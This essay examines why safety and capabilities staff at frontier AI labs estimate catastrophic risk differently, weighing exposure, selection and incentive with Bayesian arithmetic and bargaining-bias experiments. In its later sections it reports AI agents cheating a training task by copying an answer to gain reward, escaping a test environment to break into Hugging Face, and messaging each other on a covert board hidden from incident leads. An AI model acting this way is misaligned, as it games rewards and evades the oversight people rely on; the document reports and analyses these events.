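# Why safety and capabilities staff at the same AI lab disagree about risk

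## Two kinds of staff and three explanations for their disagreement

People who build advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how dangerous it is. Some expect accidents and abuses like those societies have learned to manage with other technologies. Others think AI could kill everyone. Staff disagree within companies as well as between them. Two colleagues may use the same unreleased models and hold the same kind of shares, yet give very different odds of a catastrophe.

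People usually describe disagreement about risk within an AI lab as a split between staff who make the models more capable and staff who try to make them safe. Such a split has three common explanations. The two groups may have seen different things, people with different views may have taken different jobs, or the jobs may reward different views.

### How a lab builds and tests a model

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their main product is the large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person sets by hand. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting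 model contains a great deal of information but only continues text. In the second stage, called post-training, staff turn it into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, train it to refuse certain requests, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

Staff test the model throughout, measuring how well it writes code or reasons, what harm it could do in the wrong hands, and whether its safeguards hold. Labs publish some of the results in a system card, which Axios (2026), in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, describes as a record of a model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. At OpenAI, a four-person panel led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter can halt a release it finds unsafe, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). Testing time can be short. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of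 yet another AI safety expert*, reported that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

Capabilities staff work mainly on making models more capable. They gather and filter training data, run small experiments to decide which ideas to test at larger scale, build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and keep thousands of chips running for weeks without a crash. Safety staff work mainly on making models behave as intended, measuring their dangers, or limiting misuse. They read records of what a model did, attack its safeguards to find weaknesses, and build filters that block requests for help with weapons.

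OpenAI once used nearly these categories. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) described a staff of around 100 working on capabilities, safety, and policy, which dealt with the governance of AI. By 2026 the safety staff alone numbered about 200, according to Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, recorded in the trial log *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Kolter said one team works on guardrails and evaluations, and another on the "preparedness framework", the company's rules for handling severe risks. An alignment team helps train models to fit human values, a model policy team writes the specification for how models should behave, and others investigate. The safety staff can therefore include both people who block scams and people who worry about extinction.

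### Work that belongs to both groups

The best-known hard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better answer from each of many pairs written by a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the lab then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers who worried about AI wanted the method because nobody can write down "do what people want" as a formula. It also makes a model much more pleasant to use, and so easier to sell. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-invented the method and also led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, according to the biography on Amodei's website.

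*Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the book *Empire of AI* (Hao, 2025), lists RLHF, code generation and scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with size, data and computing power) among the projects that began as safety work and then brought OpenAI commercial success. Many people who feared AI felt that the company had turned their work against its purpose. Others who feared AI defended the work. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argued that the method mattered little to revenue, that others would have developed it anyway, and that safety research accounts for only a small part of progress in capabilities. The AI safety company Conjecture called that argument dangerous, arguing that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, so nobody can count on a rival to do the same work soon after. Both sides took the danger seriously, so the fact that an engineer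 works on RLHF is weak evidence of what the engineer thinks of the risk.

Dangerous-capability testing has the same problem. A tester wants to know the most that a model could do for a determined attacker. If the model fails to break into a computer, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor instructions. So the tester improves the instructions, adds tools, allows more attempts and sometimes trains the model further on the task. A product team would do much the same to improve the model's performance. Customers may also want the skill that makes the model dangerous. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, explained why the company had held back its Mythos-class model, which it feared people could use for cyber warfare. She said customers accepted the reasoning but still wanted access.

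Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model when it computes an answer. Suppose a researcher looking for signs of deception finds a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model invents a source. Engineers use the finding to reduce invented sources, and sales rise. The researcher did safety work and the product improved. This fits Daniela Amodei's account of the business. Companies do not want a model that makes things up, so in her view safety and sales were fully aligned until recently. She now sees a tension over timing, since capabilities grow faster than anyone can study the risks. People also disagree about whether interpretability is safety work at all. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, counts interpretability and fairness as parts of AI safety and mentions acquaintances who would not.

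Classifying people by their main work settles many of these cases, though not all. The remaining errors shrink the measured difference between the groups. If a tenth of each group belongs in the other, and their views follow their actual work, a true gap of ten percentage points between the groups' average estimates will look like a gap of eight.

### The division inside OpenAI before 2024

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its 2019 decision to add a profit-making arm exposed differences among its staff. Joshua Achiam, an employee, later recalled that he had opposed any commercialization at the time (Achiam, 2023). At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, then vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as vice president of safety and policy, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Daniela Amodei says all seven founders had done a mixture of capabilities,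 safety and policy work, which suggests that the split was not simply between safety staff and capabilities staff. Accounts of their motives vary. Hao describes a fundamental disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over how seriously to take the possibility that AI devastates civilization. In 2026 Dario Amodei cited a different vision and a lack of trust (Business Today, 2026). The journalist Keach Hagey, whose account The Decoder summarises, adds a struggle over control and recognition.

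In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that traced the dismissal to two factions, one keen to commercialize quickly and one afraid for humanity's survival. According to Tech Policy Press, that report drew on ten current and former employees. Their accounts can establish that there were factions, but not how many of their colleagues belonged to neither. The board gave a different reason, that Altman had not been candid with it, and more than 500 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The factions also did not match the two kinds of staff very well. Meyer describes arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team, a different group from the engineers who train models. A run of resignations followed in 2024.

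### What a risk estimate has to state

A risk estimate is the probability someone gives that AI will cause a specified catastrophe within a specified period. In conversation people shorten it to "p(doom)", the probability of doom, and often don't say which catastrophe or period they mean. Listeners then can't tell if two colleagues agree, whether both say 10% or one says 10% and the other 30%.

An estimate of AI risk depends on how the outcome is defined. In the usage Hao describes, a catastrophic outcome kills most people and an existential one kills everybody. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host, Daniel Filan, offered a wider definition of existential risk that includes anything that limits humanity's future about as drastically as extinction would. His guest, Christiano, drew no sharp line and preferred to think about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. By that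 measure, someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction, and no loss otherwise, expects to lose 10% of that potential. Someone who is certain that AI will waste a tenth of it without killing anyone expects the same loss but puts the chance of extinction at zero.

The period matters just as much. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% every year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the chance over thirty years is about 26%. A colleague who holds the same belief but is thinking of thirty years instead of ten will seem almost three times as worried.

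Conditions are the easiest part to miss. Many people give the odds of disaster on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If that is the only route to catastrophe they have in mind, then

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence).

Someone who sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by a given date, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it comes, can truthfully put the risk at 30% if they assume it arrives, or at 10% if they allow for the chance that it doesn't. Lab staff have long disagreed about timing. OpenAI's employees used to vote every year on when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, would arrive. Their answers varied widely, and half of them bet on arrival within 15 years, according to Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind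 OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*. Two people who agree on how dangerous such a system would be can still give different overall estimates because one expects it sooner. Estimates also depend on unstated assumptions about what others will do in the meantime. One person might give the odds if safety work stops today, while another counts the fixes that colleagues will probably find.

Public statements mix all of these forms. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several, including one about extinction within a decade, one about the chance that things go "really, really badly" with no date given, and one about what would follow if someone built superintelligence without better alignment. Putting them on one scale would create false disagreement. Axios also noted that people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

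### Exposure, selection and incentive

When two people estimate the same risk and still disagree, one possible explanation is exposure, meaning what each has learned from direct contact with frontier systems, including unreleased ones. Exposure can raise or lower a person's estimate. Someone may grow more afraid after a week of reading records of a model that cheated on its tests, or less afraid after a week of watching the same model fail at simple chores.

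Selection covers differences that arise, without anyone changing their mind, because people with different views enter, choose or leave different jobs. Hao describes online AI safety forums that encouraged readers to take jobs at the big labs and act as watchdogs. Recruits who came through these forums were worried before they started. Irpan points out that people who stay off safety teams aren't necessarily unconcerned; their concern may just be too small to make them drop their present work.

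Incentive is pressure from pay, career, status or identity on what a person believes or says. An employee may fear a disaster and keep quiet about it, or may come to sincerely believe what is comfortable to believe. When Achiam wrote in defence of Altman during the 2023 crisis, he disclosed that he stood to gain financially from working at OpenAI and invited readers to discount his opinion. The disclosure shows that he had a motive, but not whether it affected what he believed or wrote. Safety staff have incentives too. Hao reports that funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good, rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, and that money drew some people into the field while ideology drew others.

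Ruth, an invented engineer, keeps training runs going at a frontier lab. She joined from a search company in 2022 because the work looked exciting, and she had already read the arguments about extinction and found them weak. Since then she has seen dozens of alarming faults turn up in new models and seen her colleagues fix them. She owns shares that a stock-market listing would make very valuable, and most of her friends are on her team. She puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036 at 1%.

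Exposure predicts that answer because, in her experience, problems get fixed. Selection predicts it because a person who thought the danger was large would probably have turned down the job or asked for a different one. Incentive predicts it because, if she believed the risk was 20%, she would have to ask herself every morning why she worked there. Each explanation accounts for her whole opinion without the other two. All three also fit a safety researcher who says 20%. That researcher sees frightening test results, took the job because of an existing worry, and has a career that would lose some of its point if the worry went away.

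The causes can also offset each other. Ruth may have arrived at 1%, seen things that would have moved her to 5%, and talked herself back down because of the shares. Or nothing she saw may have made any difference. Her answer is the same in both histories, and neither shows whether 1% is right, since a person can reach a correct number for a bad reason. To tell the histories apart, an observer would need evidence besides her current opinion, such as what she said in 2022 or what a colleague with the same shares and a different job says now.

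## What a comparison between colleagues can and cannot show

Suppose Ruth has a colleague on the safety team who can open the same unreleased models, holds the same kind of shares, and says 20% where Ruth says 1%. It is tempting to conclude that neither of them got their number by looking at the models. Applied to whole groups, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capabilities staff and safety staff at one lab have had about the same exposure to frontier systems.
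2. Their average risk estimates still differ.
3. So exposure does not explain the difference.
4. So selection or incentive explains it.

Comparing people within one lab removes most of the differences between companies that could explain why they disagree about risk. If a safety researcher at Anthropic is more worried than an infrastructure engineer at OpenAI, for example, the reason could be the models each company trains or what each chief executive tells the staff.

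Colleagues at the same lab may not have seen the same evidence. Some may have permission to read test records but not read them, and an engineer who spends the week on broken chips may learn little about how the model behaves.

A survey of 20 people in each group may be too small to establish that the averages differ. Suppose individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, so they typically fall about that far from their group's average. The typical chance error in the gap between the averages is then 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 6 points, so two groups with the same true average would show a gap of 6 points or more about a third of the time.

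The inference that exposure explains nothing is weaker still, because it assumes that the same evidence changes everyone's views by the same amount. Attributing the disagreement to selection or incentives by elimination also works only if nothing else could explain it. A new engineer may, for example, hear good arguments from teammates, and so learn something without contact with frontier systems or a financial incentive to agree.

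### Subtracting one group from the other

A simple model makes the argument easier to check. Write each person's estimate as a sum:

estimate = baseline + exposure + selection + incentive + noise

The baseline is a common starting point, such as the average estimate of informed outsiders. The next three terms express the three explanations in percentage points. Selection here means how far the person's view differed from the baseline before they took the job. Noise covers rounding, mood and misread questions.

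Now average each group and subtract capabilities staff from safety staff. The baseline disappears because both groups share it. In large groups the noise mostly averages out. If exposure had the same effect on both groups, it disappears too, which leaves

gap = difference in selection + difference in incentive.

The comparison measures only the combined effect of selection and incentive. A gap of 17 points could be 17 from selection and none from incentive, or 5 from selection and 12 from incentive. It could even be 25 from selection and −8 from incentive, if working for the same company pulls the two groups together. Surveying more people would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each.

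Subtracting one group's average estimate from the other's also does not show that exposure to the models had a small effect. If contact with the models had raised every employee's estimate by 30 points, the gap between the groups would be the same. Finding out whether insiders as a whole have seen something alarming requires comparing them with people outside the company.

### Adding people outside the company

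Imagine a survey of four groups with these average estimates, all invented:

| | Outside the lab | Inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers and staff | 5% | 8% |
| Safety researchers and staff | 22% | 25% |

The gap between capabilities researchers outside the lab and safety staff inside it is 20 points. Being inside the lab is associated with 3 of those points, both in capabilities work (8 − 5) and in safety work (25 − 22). Role is associated with the other 17, both outside the lab (22 − 5) and inside it (25 − 8). Someone who compared only a worried safety employee with a relaxed university engineer, and attributed the whole difference to what insiders have seen, would overstate the effect of being inside almost sevenfold.

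In this example, the outside column has a 17-point gap even though the people in it have never used the lab's unreleased models. So a gap of that size can arise without secret knowledge, although the gap inside the lab could still have causes of its own.

Even the 3 points may not come from exposure. People who expect AI to become very powerful soon are more likely to apply to a frontier lab, and the same expectation gives them more reason to worry. If the capabilities staff already averaged 8% before they started, nothing they saw afterwards changed that average. The difference would then come from selection into the company rather than between jobs within it. Exposure could also have had an effect larger than 3 points, which incentives partly cancelled, as may have happened with Ruth.

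### When the same evidence moves people differently

The sum above treats exposure as a fixed number of points, but a careful reasoner would not update that way. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, new evidence multiplies a person's odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if it isn't. Raising an estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 8% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.65. If a colleague who starts at 22% sees the same evidence and interprets it the same way, their estimate rises to about 32%. The gap between the two estimates grows from 17 points to 24, and anyone who just subtracts the percentages would wrongly attribute the extra 7 points to selection or incentive.

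Comparing odds instead of percentages easily fixes that problem. The more worried person's odds are about 5.4 times the other's both before and after. But this works only if people agree on the likelihood ratio, and they may well not.

Suppose two new employees both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. In their first month, a model cheats on a test and the staff catch it. Aisha expects advanced AI to develop its own aims. She would give such an incident a 60% chance if catastrophe were coming and a 20% chance if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds become 3 to 9, and her estimate rises to 25%. Ben thinks the real danger is faults that nobody finds. He would expect models to hide their cheating if catastrophe were coming, so he gives a caught incident a 30% chance in that case and a 60% chance otherwise. His likelihood ratio is one half, and his estimate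 falls to about 5%.

Two people who started out in agreement and had nothing to gain from either answer now differ by 20 points after equal exposure to the incident. Exposure helps explain the difference here, because without the incident they would still agree.

A defender of the original argument could answer that this is still selection, because Aisha will probably end up in safety work and Ben in capabilities. In a sense it is, but in the usual selection story worried people take the safety jobs, and a survey of Aisha and Ben on their first day would have found no difference in worry. They differed in their background theory, meaning their beliefs about how AI works and what a dangerous system would look like.

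Bayes' rule can also help distinguish a background theory from an excuse, because if one result lowers a person's estimate, the opposite result has to raise it. If the model had passed without cheating, Aisha's estimate would have fallen to about 5% and Ben's would have risen to about 16%, given their assumptions. Ben should be able to say before the test that a clean result would raise his estimate. If he finds a caught fault reassuring and would have found a clean result reassuring too, his theory isn't the reason he is reassured.

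Some evidence suggests that AI experts hold different background theories. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and switch off and the other as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. When asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry respondents 3.57 on a five-point scale where 5 means strong agreement.

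Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, ranging from a vivid account of near-term danger to a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Participants' views barely changed, whichever text they read. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, which is plausible, but a reading of under five minutes is also very little exposure compared with a year inside a lab.

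Another of Field's results suggests that exposure to the arguments about risk may also matter. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. Two colleagues could have equal access to the models but differ widely in how well they know the arguments. However, people who already worry may also be more likely to read about the subject. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and the survey did not compare colleagues within a company.

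### Assigning the roles at random

An ideal experiment would avoid most of these problems. A lab would hire a few hundred engineers and randomly assign them to pretraining or the safety team. It would show both teams the same test records for a year, then ask everyone for a risk estimate. Random assignment would spread worried and unworried people roughly evenly across the teams, along with other differences between them. Any gap too large to be explained by chance would have to come from the jobs.

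No company is likely to staff its teams that way. The closest real version is an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995), reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They used a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. They paired students, randomly made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of material. Each student knew that the other had the same material. A judge had also read it and set an award of $30,560, which the students did not learn until the end.

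Before bargaining, each student wrote down what a fair settlement would be and guessed what the judge had awarded. Landeo (2014) explains in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* that these answers stayed private, so nobody could gain by bluffing, and that a guess within $5,000 of the award earned a dollar. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both sides submitted a figure, and if the figures did not meet, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. After six failed rounds, the judge's award applied. Each $10,000 was worth one real dollar, according to the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006).

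Some students learned their role before they opened the file, while others learned it only after reading the file and writing down both judgments. When roles came first, plaintiffs and defendants gave significantly different answers to both questions, each leaning towards their own side. Those pairs also settled less often, and took longer when they did, than pairs who learned their roles after reading.

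Students who did not yet know their role could hardly slant their guesses towards it, so the smaller gap in their predictions is no surprise. Their easier settlements are more informative. By the time they negotiated, they had the same roles and the same money at stake as everyone else, so a wish to win can't explain the difference. It mattered whether people knew their side while they were taking in the evidence. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the design was that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

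An earlier experiment with the same case, from 1993, gives an idea of the size of the bias. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) summarise it in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. The 160 students knew their roles from the start. Students playing plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than those playing defendants did, a difference of nearly half the actual award, and their figure for a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Each side also remembered more of the arguments that favoured it.

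*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a follow-up in which half of 98 business students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. The average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that just telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

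It is less certain how much the timing of roles matters. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in a laboratory. Settlements were again rarer when people knew their role before reading, but the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the weight to there being no effect. They still called the replication a success, partly because how people weighed the arguments for their own side accounted for the drop in settlements. That verdict is generous, and the original effect size can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

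Other research also shows that a person's role can bias their predictions. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students argue a real insider-trading case in class, with sides assigned at random. Over 50% of those who argued for the petitioner predicted the petitioner would win, compared with less than 20% of those who argued for the respondent. Students who played the judge fell in between. In most classes the bias appeared within 40 minutes, and reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. The students had no client and earned no fee, so this kind of bias can arise without a large shareholding.

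A courtroom is still an odd comparison for an AI lab, because plaintiff and defendant are opponents, while safety and capabilities staff are supposed to want the same product to work safely. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a slightly closer comparison, an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated a case of university cheating on behalf of either the university or the student. The participants' roles biased their judgments even though the researchers had told them all to be fair and objective.

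Lab staff usually know their job before they see the internal evidence, like the students who learned their roles first. Unlike those students, though, most lab staff chose their side. The same problem affects research on working lawyers, whose predictions favour their own clients. Spamann notes that lawyers have some choice about which side to work for, so the bias could exist before the case begins. The experiments show that a role can create a gap even when people haven't chosen their side, but they don't measure how much of the gap at a real lab arose that way.

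### Comparisons that could separate selection from incentive

The most direct check would be for a lab to ask every new hire for a risk estimate after they sign but before they see anything internal, then ask the same people again two years later. Suppose safety staff and capabilities staff are 17 points apart the second time. If they were already 15 points apart on arrival, selection explains most of the gap. If they were 4 points apart on arrival, the other 13 points developed after they joined.

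Incentives would not explain all of those 13 points, since Aisha and Ben drifted apart without any. So the first questionnaire should also describe possible test results and ask which would raise or lower the person's estimate. The survey should also follow the same individuals, because if the worried engineers quit in the meantime, the capabilities average will fall without anyone changing their mind. Where no lab has run such a survey, old blog posts and interviews can stand in for it, though they cover only people who liked to write about the subject.

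People who move between capabilities and safety work offer another comparison, because they keep the same temperament and education. Suppose a few engineers move from pretraining to a safety team, and over the next year their average risk estimate rises from 8% to 14%. Meanwhile, the estimate among engineers who stay rises from 8% to 10%, perhaps because a new model alarmed everybody. The estimate then rises 4 percentage points more among those who moved. But the move may not have caused this difference, since some engineers may have asked to transfer because their views were already changing. A reorganisation that moves people without consulting them would be better evidence.

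Asking staff to list the weaknesses in their own position, as the business students did, would be easy to try. A large drop in the gap would suggest that people had been neglecting evidence they already had. It would not prove that their jobs made them neglect it, since people who chose a side years ago may do the same. The exercise may also work less well outside a classroom. Stark and Milyavsky mention a later study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which researchers could not reproduce the benefit.

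Finally, one can compare what people say about risk before and after their pay stops depending on it. If an engineer puts the risk at 1% while employed and at 15% a month after selling their last shares, with no new evidence in between, the earlier estimate looks like a result of the job. But people who leave are not a random sample of staff, and many take jobs with their own incentives.

A former employee who doesn't change their answer is harder to interpret. Engel and Glöckner had pointed out that this kind of bias persists after people give up the role, when they no longer have a motive to distort their view. Spamann therefore avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for the bias in the law students. So if Ruth sells her shares, leaves the industry and still says 1%, she may have believed it before she was hired or come to believe it at work.

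## How similar the exposure is inside one lab

The argument that selection or incentives explain the disagreement assumes that colleagues have had about the same exposure. Ruth and her colleague on the safety team can log in to the same systems, so they have the same access, meaning the models and documents they may open. But their exposure also depends on attention, meaning what their jobs make them look at, and on timing, meaning how early they see a new model.

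Unequal exposure distorts the comparison mainly when it follows role, so that one group sees more of something than the other.

### Who may open what

OpenAI restricts what its own staff can see. Employees need clearance for each project, a practice called "information tenting". The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that people working on o1, an early model built to reason at length before answering, could discuss it only with cleared colleagues. SiliconANGLE (2025) described restrictions on code, data and even conversations between teams. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the restrictions also apply between senior staff. Gizmodo reported that Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer, described Slack workspaces with layered permissions and company news that reached the press before the staff.

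These accounts all concern OpenAI. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders from the safety group Redwood Research, describes some compartmentalisation at AI companies generally. They still think that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive.

Labs restrict information by project, in groups called "tents", so two capabilities researchers in different tents may know as little about each other's work as either knows about the safety team's. This mostly makes individual risk estimates vary more. It would bias the comparison between safety and capabilities staff if safety staff usually joined a tent late, when a model was nearly ready for release.

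Staff also learn a lot by talking to each other, which depends on how safe they feel doing so. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of a serious security incident. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes their reply that talk about the firings was making current employees "afraid to speak". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". If the three are right about the mood, people like Ruth now hear less about safety findings.

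### How early each group sees a new model

Capabilities staff watch a model from the first days of training. Much of the safety team's work starts later, because a test for deception usually needs a model that can already follow instructions. That work can also be rushed, as it was for GPT-4o, when the team had nine days. Similar complaints have continued. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report on two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time.

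Insiders have sometimes had a long lead over the public. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten. Competition has since shortened the lead. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after staff began using it internally. Overall, Buck and Anders guess that working inside a lab is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the staff they asked gave a similar median answer.

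If everything private at a lab is worth ten or eleven weeks of waiting, the part that one colleague has and another lacks is probably worth less. That gives the premise some support, but the guess is about how useful the information is for making AI go well, not how much it changes a risk estimate. Some of the staff they know had moderately changed their view of misalignment, the danger that AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, after learning how the company trains its models. Others said the inside information had made little difference.

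### What the job makes people look at

Ruth spends her week on benchmark scores, runs that crashed overnight, and training curves, which plot the fall in a model's errors. Her colleague reads incident reports, transcripts from deception tests, and records of attempts to coax weapons advice out of the model. Each could open the other's files, but neither has much time to.

Staff have less and less time because AI agents now produce so much of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' interactive working hours at the company outnumbered employees' by six to one in August 2026. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so employees build tools to watch the agents. What a person sees then depends on what the tool picks out.

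The same event can look different to people who read different records of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program during training. It instead exploited a weakness to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for completing the task. A chart of average scores would count that attempt as a success, and someone would have to read the transcript to find out that the agent cheated.

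A safety researcher could easily overestimate how often models misbehave from the records they read each day. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks and does something seriously wrong in 1,000 of them. A filter flags 1,900 records, of which 950 are real cases. A researcher who took the flagged records for a fair sample would conclude that the model misbehaves in half of its tasks, which is 500 times the true rate of one in a thousand.

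Safety researchers know that their reading is a filtered sample, and a careful one will correct for this, though it is hard to do by intuition after a year of reading little else. However, an estimate of extinction risk depends only partly on how often things go wrong. It also depends on whether a model can do something irreversible at all, and a single genuine example may be more informative about that than the average of a million uneventful tasks.

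Ruth's sample is skewed the opposite way. Suppose a new model has 100 faults, 80 of which crash a run or lower a score. Engineers fix 76 of those. The other 20 don't affect the scores, or raise them as the copied answer did, so nobody notices them. In Ruth's experience engineers fix 95% of faults, but they actually fix 76%, and a worried colleague would most want to know about the 20 she never sees. How much that matters depends on whether an unnoticed fault is likely to be dangerous, which is close to what she and her colleague disagree about.

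Capabilities staff also see alarming evidence. The people who train models are the first to see how quickly the models improve, and anyone who believes that powerful AI is dangerous has reason to worry more when it seems closer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, had spent three years researching model training.

Even the best internal evidence leaves much about the pace of AI progress unsettled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration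 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Two colleagues could therefore read the same confidential file and, in good faith, form opposite impressions of the pace.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot found that their models had been involved in similar episodes. For once, capabilities and safety staff across the industry learned of the same alarming event within days of each other.

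Only some staff inside OpenAI knew that agents had been leaving one another messages on a covert board. An internal team noticed activity on it around 26 May, and staff handling another security incident came across it on 27 June. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know it existed on 6 July, WIRED reported from the company's postmortem. Whether staff knew about the board seems to have depended on which team they were in.

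Exposure was also unequal afterwards. Everyone could read the 37-page postmortem, but OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. In a letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) said that new reporting suggested the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. If so, investigators knew things that colleagues relying on the published account did not.

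The incidents clearly frightened people at the labs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, writes that they spooked many researchers there. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a blogger's collection of early reactions, includes one from an apparently shaken OpenAI researcher and Sam Altman's remark that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Soon afterwards, more than 1,000 lab employees signed a letter on slowing AI development. None of this evidence separates safety staff from capabilities staff, and nobody published estimates from the same people before and after the incidents. Coxon said in September that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That is one former employee's impression, but it is some evidence that the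 incidents did not change everyone's mind.

The shock may have moved capabilities staff more than safety staff. Astral Codex Ten finds it hard to understand why anyone changed their mind, since people who worry about AI had predicted this sort of thing for years. Under Bayes' rule, an event that someone expected either way is weak evidence. Suppose the safety researcher, at 20%, thought a break-in like this had a 90% chance of happening if catastrophe was coming and a 75% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the estimate rises to 23%. Suppose Ruth, at 1%, had put those chances at 30% and 5%. Her ratio is 6, and her estimate rises to about 6%. Ruth has changed her mind far more than her colleague, but the gap between them has narrowed only from 19 points to about 17.

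She may also have found good reasons not to be alarmed. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests, and it said that the benchmark contained more than a hundred tasks that nobody could solve, so a persistent agent had little left to try except cheating. An engineer can see these as problems to fix. Some people who worry about AI were also cautious about drawing conclusions from the incident. Buck Shlegeris argued that it did not show that alignment training fails, because he suspected that OpenAI had never applied any to some of the models.

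### Why senior staff might worry more

If exposure to frontier systems raises concern, the most exposed staff should be the most concerned. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was writing in a personal capacity about AI developers as a whole, and gave no figures. Safety researchers also talk more to each other, so his remark may describe only senior people in one part of one company.

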